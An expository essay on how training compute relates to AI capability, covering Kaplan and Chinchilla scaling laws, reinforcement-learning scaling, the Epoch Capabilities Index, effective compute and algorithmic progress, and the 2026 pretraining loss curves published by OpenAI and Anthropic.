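Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Starting from a loss of 4.0, four tenfold increases in compute reduce it to 3.57, 3.18, 2.83 and 2.52. The proportional cut stays the same, but the absolute cut shrinks from 0.43 at the first increase to 0.31 at the fourth.

Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. That number is very sensitive to the exponent. Before correcting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.057, which would put the number below 200,000. They recommend the corrected exponent for predictions.

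The formula can't hold indefinitely, because under it the loss falls toward zero, and nobody can predict every next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down at or before 8.6e23 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude. GPT-4's estimated training compute is 24 times that figure.

### Chinchilla and the floor under the loss

DeepMind's later experiments included such a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and varied the model size within each. Every budget had a best size, with higher losses on either side of it. They also fitted a formula to the results:

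L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69.

Their numbers turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and found that the formula fit them poorly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit worse. The original formula also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected version is

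L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

and its best ratio is about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods.

With C = 6ND and the best split between parameters and tokens, the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−0.178), so each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by 34 percent. The table applies the corrected formula to round values of the index.

| Index, GPT-4 = 0 | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Cut in total loss from the row above |
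|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2.1e21 | 0.428 | 2.245 | |
| −3 | 2.1e22 | 0.284 | 2.101 | 6.4% |
| −2 | 2.1e23 | 0.188 | 2.005 | 4.5% |
| −1 | 2.1e24 | 0.125 | 1.942 | 3.2% |
| 0 | 2.1e25 | 0.083 | 1.900 | 2.2% |
| +1 | 2.1e26 | 0.055 | 1.872 | 1.5% |

These are predictions for Chinchilla's recipe, not the losses of GPT-4 or any other released model. Only the first row is within the range of the nine fixed budgets.

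With a floor, the returns to compute look worse than under the 2020 formula if one measures total loss, but better if one measures only the loss above the floor. No amount of compute can halve the total loss in any row, since half of it would be below the floor of 1.82. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times more compute, compared with a million times more to halve the loss under the 2020 formula. Loss above the floor is arguably the more meaningful measure, but using it requires knowing where the floor is. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate of the floor, E, a standard error of 0.03, which is more than a third of the loss above the floor at GPT-4's compute.

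### The same compute, different losses

The two teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. The 2020 results implied that ten times more compute should go toward a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, 3.2. They attribute the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of parameter adjustments at each point in training. The earlier team had used one schedule length for all runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

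The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and 1.97 for Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. A run with the best split between parameters and tokens could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so Gopher's poor split was equivalent to losing 0.30 on the index.

The extra compute can be much larger for small models trained on a lot of text. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. If the formula held for Alibaba's recipe, a run with the best split between parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute. Qwen3-8B scores −1.08 on the index, but its loss would match that of a well-balanced run at −2.10. Training it this way may still have been reasonable, because a small model takes less compute to run.

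Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size can reach the same loss with at most about 20 percent more compute, or 0.08 on the index.

### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the straight lines in these charts make steeply rising compute requirements look like steady progress. In the 2020 chart of loss against compute, the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis about half of one. Stretching both axes to fill the frame makes the line look steep. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Ord notes that computer scientists would rarely consider a method practical if the resources it needed grew that fast.

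Ord thinks OpenAI's charts for o1 look even worse. They plot the share of correct answers on a linear axis against compute on a logarithmic one, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required. Better algorithms reduce that compute by some factor, but Ord thinks they don't change the shape of the curve.

Ord is right about the cost, and the compute index has the same weakness as the charts. But *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* points out that returns always diminished under the scaling laws from these experiments, and that the real worry would be results below the predicted curve. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, accepts the diminishing returns and concludes that developers must keep finding gains in hardware, algorithms and systems to afford the next increase in compute.

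The main reply to Ord is that small changes in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. Chinchilla's loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was about 4 percent lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, it scored 67.6 percent, compared with Gopher's 60.0, so it gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers. DeepMind had also changed the optimizer, the tokenizer and the mix of training text, which may explain part of the difference.

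Accuracy can also be defined in ways other than 1 divided by the loss. Loss is a logarithm, so a model with a loss of 6 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 403 equally likely tokens, while at a loss of 3 the number is 20. In Ord's example, a millionfold increase in compute halves the loss from 6 to 3 but cuts the number of choices by a factor of 20. Counting choices makes less difference at the low losses of recent models, where going from 2.0 to 1.9 only reduces the choices from 7.4 to 6.7.

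Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability, but left the question for further research. Ord also allows that financial returns and other real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to measure the value of the models' work. They could train a series of models with the same recipe, give them all the same paid work and compare the value of the results with the cost of training. If a tenfold increase in compute, at about ten times the cost, makes a model's work more than ten times as valuable, the rising cost is no reason to forgo the increase. If the value only doubles, Ord's pessimism is justified, at least for the returns on that step. Neither of the two loss experiments measured the value of work, and a benchmark such as MMLU is a poor substitute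 because nobody knows what a percentage point on it is worth.

### Reinforcement learning

A tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning may buy a very different amount. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve math problems. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. An S-shaped curve fit the results more reliably than a power law:

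R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

This is the sigmoid that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores, written in terms of C instead of its logarithm, but here C includes only the compute used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at the halfway point, and B is the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

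On such a curve, the value of a tenfold step depends on where it starts. With B = 2, about the value for their best recipe, a step centered on C_mid brings 82 percent of the total possible gain. The next tenfold step brings 9 percent, leaving almost nothing to gain. A larger model can raise the ceiling. A mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

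Others describe the gains with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, a shape with no ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The two curves were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. Beyond it, the math-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on math and code leveled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tasks than for math. Even a full doubling is only 0.30 orders of magnitude, so the test doesn't show which shape would hold over a tenfold increase.

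Google DeepMind researchers tested longer extrapolations on much smaller systems. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave the agents chess-style Elo ratings by comparing their scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, the agent with ten times more compute would win about 80 percent of comparisons in Starpilot and 78 percent in Craftax.

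The ratings were predictable up to a hundredfold increase in compute, but the average game score was not. Zheng and colleagues also found that the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

A tenfold increase in the compute for a small training stage barely changes a model's total, so steps in these experiments don't translate directly into steps on the compute index. The result of reinforcement learning also depends on the earlier stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* covers pretraining budgets from 6.5e16 to 6.5e19 FLOP. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining did better after fine-tuning on puzzle solutions, so they were already ahead when reinforcement learning began.

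### When the recipes differ

These experiments hold the recipe fixed to isolate the effect of compute, so none of them can show what a tenfold gap in compute means between two developers' models, or between models released years apart. Even the losses aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the tokenizer and the test text. The same problem affects comparisons of the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own models.

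A better training recipe can improve a model more than any increase in compute. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated performance ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. If those estimates are right, a developer using the original recipe could increase reinforcement learning compute by several orders of magnitude and still not match one who had made that change.

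## Released models, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Researchers need a common capability score to study how training compute relates to capability across models from different developers and years. A single benchmark can't provide this score for long, because a test that distinguished between the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

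Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(q − d))),

where q is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. This is the same S shape that Epoch AI uses to impute compute from scores, with an unknown capability in place of the logarithm of compute.

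The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. Models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models. If models A and B both have scores on an easy benchmark, and B and C both have scores on a hard one, B's scores link A to C. A computer adjusts every q, d and a until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

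Scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope a. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, much as a compute index needs a reference run and a unit. For the public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead uses two models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale those models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

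To make the numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related them to time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The fitted formula, e^(3.69q − 4.58), gives the time horizon in minutes. The table applies it to six models.

| Model | Capability (q) | Predicted time horizon | Compute index, GPT-4 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
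| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | +0.26 (imputed) |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes | +0.48 (imputed) |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | below about +0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | +1.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | below GPT-4.5 |

The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so comparing capability with compute is circular only for the two models with imputed figures. The limit for o3 comes from Epoch AI's judgment that o3 took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Grok 4 would then have taken at least about eight times as much compute as o3 to reach the same capability less than three months later.

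Two models with the same overall score can also be good at different things. Claude models, for example, score higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A company's newer model can be more capable than its predecessor despite using less training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although each earlier GPT had used more than the one before. GPT-5 is still 0.56 units more capable than GPT-4.5, which is close to what the frontier as a whole was gaining in a year (about 0.55 units).

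Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared in the autumn of 2024, made tripling compute in the much smaller post-training stage at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. From limited data, Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches one that would otherwise have needed $200 million and $2 million, a reduction of 0.96 orders of magnitude in the total.

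OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5. But a larger model takes more time and compute to run through the exercises used in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more post-training data. Anthropic was ahead in programming, so a smaller model that was ready sooner made commercial sense.

GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 took more compute overall. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, and its later estimate of 9.4e26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this.

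How much less compute GPT-5 took than GPT-4.5 is unclear, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4.5's total. Imputation gives 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, but it would also rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. In the GPT-5 article, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at around $200 million but also expects its training cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, $200 million buys 1.4e26 FLOP and $500 million buys 3.6e26. The three compute figures span 0.75 orders of magnitude.

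The same change in methods probably shows up across the industry. The best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth in raw compute did not speed up to match. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the acceleration to reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more computation at the time of answering. But results on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

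Developers also seem to have made this change at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models drove the 2024 acceleration and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, as nostalgebraist suspects, the same amount of compute produced more capable models at OpenAI than at Anthropic for about a year.

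### Adding efficiency to the scale

Effective compute is an attempt to count such gains. It is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. If a model took C FLOP and its methods are A times as efficient as those used for the reference run, its effective compute is A × C, and

log₁₀(AC ÷ C_ref) = log₁₀(C ÷ C_ref) + log₁₀ A.

The first term on the right is the ordinary compute index. The second is the efficiency gain, also in orders of magnitude.

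A hypothetical model from March 2025, two years after GPT-4, trained with 6.3e25 FLOP, has a compute index of +0.48. If efficiency had tripled each year, A would be 9, which adds 0.95 to the index. Training an equally capable model with GPT-4's methods would then have taken 5.7e26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's total. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumed rate.

| Efficiency gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Gain over two years | Effective compute index |
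|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.48 | 0.95 | +1.43 |
| 6 times | 0.78 | 1.56 | +2.03 |
| 60 times | 1.78 | 3.56 | +4.03 |

In the 2024 Situational Awareness essays, Aschenbrenner assumed that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by roughly half an order of magnitude a year. He expected the two together to add three to six orders of magnitude over GPT-4 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five.

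The physical half of that count has been fairly accurate. GPT-6 Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would put its index at +1.75, and the estimate is +1.65. The algorithmic half is harder to check because it depends on what counts as an algorithm. Aschenbrenner kept a separate category, "unhobbling", for changes such as giving models tools or teaching them to reason at length. An estimate of A from benchmark scores already includes the gains from reasoning, so adding unhobbling to it would count those gains twice.

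### Three times a year, or sixty

The figure of about 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given quality of text prediction fell. Prediction quality is a property of the pretrained model, so the figure excludes any gains from post-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, uses capability scores to estimate algorithmic progress at about 6 times a year. A higher estimate is to be expected, because benchmark scores also reflect post-training and the newer data include reasoning models. It doesn't mean that pretraining methods were improving twice as fast as before.

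Estimates are higher still for catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The method takes a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one. The slope of a line through those models is the rate of catch-up. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate across score levels is a factor of about 16 a year, and one weighted average is 57.

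The results for individual levels range from about 2 times a year to nearly 30,000. Some lines are fitted to only two or three models, so one unusual model can dominate the result. Dropping Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16. The median is therefore safer to use, though it could easily be off by a factor of 2 because the results are so uneven.

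Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier. The first model to reach a capability may have used more compute than it needed, and later developers know that the goal is attainable. They can also distill stronger models, and the count leaves out the compute used to train those models. Some of the apparent gain may not come from efficiency. Newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions or been tuned for that kind of test, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to answering. Missing data can also exaggerate the rate. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, including its training compute, which is unknown, would make the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply.

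These rates suit different questions. The catch-up rate matters to a regulator who wants to know how soon a small developer could reproduce what the leaders have today. The second term of effective compute measures how much further the leaders' own compute goes than it did a year ago, and 60 is much too high for that. A rate of 3 to 10 times a year seems more reasonable, with the upper part of the range including post-training.

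### When the gain depends on scale

A often varies with the amount of compute, which complicates adding the two terms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which switching to a mixture-of-experts design multiplies A by 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and by 4 at 1e25 FLOP. On the compute index, the switch adds 0.04 for the small run and 0.60 for the large one.

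If the gain grows steadily between those two points, it rises by 0.11 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of raw compute. A tenfold increase in raw compute therefore adds 1.11 orders of magnitude of effective compute under the new design. Because the innovation makes the line steeper rather than just shifting it upward, a single figure for A is meaningless without the compute scale at which it was measured.

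*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. It attributed most of the efficiency gain it could explain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Developers working with small models would have seen much less of that gain, so average rates of algorithmic progress from that period may not apply to runs of other sizes.

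Davidson shows that a company's measured gain from better training methods depends on the amount of compute at which it compares them. Suppose it trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and another, with better methods, using 3e25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 to match the new model, so the measured gain is a factor of 3.3. The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods, using only 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 to match this smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The results differ by 0.12 orders of magnitude, and each is correct for its own scale. Davidson guesses that rumored gains of 10 times a year inside AI companies come from the first kind of calculation.

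Davidson's larger question is whether automated research could keep improving AI without more chips. The second calculation is the right one for that question, since compute would stay roughly constant. Davidson expects the correction to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, because their training runs don't grow much in that time. The correction could be very large over the decade covered by the historical estimates.

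### The loss curves of 2026

Developers can measure their own efficiency far better than outsiders can, and in late 2026 two of them released some of the data. On November 22, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. It was measured before post-training, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on.

Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the tokens in the sample. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities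 to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

The loss curve is nearly flat for years and then drops. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss to 0.69 would take almost ten years at the earlier rate and about sixteen months at the later one. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

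The chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so it doesn't show whether the drop reflects a sudden jump in algorithmic progress. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can divide the drop between compute and methods. More compute probably explains some of the drop, since GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is 45 times GPT-4's total.

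A fairly ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied the accumulated improvements and unused compute in a few quick steps. gw criticizes METR for omitting this explanation and calls it the hypothesis to beat, but does not claim that it is certain.

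Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for that, some improvement before 2024 wouldn't show up, and the early part of the curve would look too flat. That would exaggerate the acceleration, but it wouldn't produce the drop in 2026.

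Research may really have sped up, perhaps with help from AI, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in 2026. Techkoll reports that on December 5, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens when working through a problem. OpenAI may have improved mostly at using extra tokens before 2026 and mostly in pretraining afterward, so that overall capability rose fairly steadily.

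METR reads Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This favors gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI, which would bend mostly OpenAI's curve. A breakthrough available to everyone, or a general boost from AI assistants, should have bent both curves by similar amounts. The evidence is still thin, with only two companies and few models after the break.

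Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because the test code and the tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second's splits it into 125, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, which makes the second model look much better.

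### Equal loss, different capability

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but not a sufficient measure of capability, and gives several counterexamples. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the scores below, which are on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. That version relies heavily on unpublished benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
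|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the ECI, which is more than the distance between the index's two anchors. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

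Kaplan chose these examples to argue against a limit based on loss alone, so they may not be typical. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* looked at open-weight reasoning models more systematically. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent, so about half of the progress came without any improvement in text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

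From GPT-4 to o3, capability rose by 0.91 units while training compute rose by less than half an order of magnitude. This fits Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability, at least if "algorithmic" includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan still considers compute vital because developers find better methods by running experiments.

### What ten times more effective compute buys

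In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each order of magnitude of effective compute raises ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, and also provides 3 times as many copies of the model running at 1.25 times the speed. One standard deviation above the median is the 84th percentile of the profession, and two is the 98th. The estimate is for AI systems that already match top human researchers, and Greenblatt calls it speculative.

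Greenblatt's main evidence is GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on exams with known distributions of human scores. GPT-4 scored higher by 1.2 standard deviations on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, and 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, an average of 1.0. He puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which works out to roughly 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations per order of magnitude, a little less than the figure he chose. GPT-4 also cost much more to run than GPT-3.5, so the comparison is not evidence that this improvement comes with the ability to run more copies.

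He also cites OpenAI's reasoning models. On competitive programming and the AIME mathematics contest, o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the model before, and OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. If the tenfold figure refers to reinforcement learning, as Greenblatt seems to assume, total training compute may have grown far less than tenfold. Comparisons with brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest larger gains, of 2 to 6 standard deviations, but they are even less similar to the case at hand.

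The ECI can be used to make a rough alternative estimate. If raw compute grows by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and efficiency by 0.78, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year works out to 0.37 units, or 9 ECI points, for each order of magnitude of effective compute. But the most capable models were often not those trained with the most compute. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its training compute, which is growth of at most 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. Using that rate for raw compute instead gives about 13 points. Both results depend on the efficiency estimate, which comes from the same capability scores, and neither shows how much practical difference the points make. Greenblatt's figure is an attempt to estimate that difference, though it is best treated as an informed guess.

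### Comparing models by raw compute

A raw compute index best predicts which of two models is more capable when one developer built both within about a year, using the same kind of post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 nearly meet these conditions, since OpenAI released them nine months apart and neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 almost certainly took more compute, and it has lower loss and a higher capability score. The prediction failed for GPT-5, which OpenAI released six months later, because its post-training was different.

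Even a large compute lead over another developer's model from the same year may bring little gain in capability. Grok 4 used at least 0.9 orders of magnitude more raw compute than o3 but was no more capable.

Comparing models from different years on the index requires a correction for efficiency of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took 0.60 orders of magnitude more compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026. Better methods would cancel that lead in 15 months if efficiency grew threefold a year, or in 9 months if it grew sixfold, so the newer model should be the more capable one despite its lower score. Over three years the correction is between 1.4 and 2.3 orders of magnitude, a range about as wide as the difference between the EU's threshold and California's.
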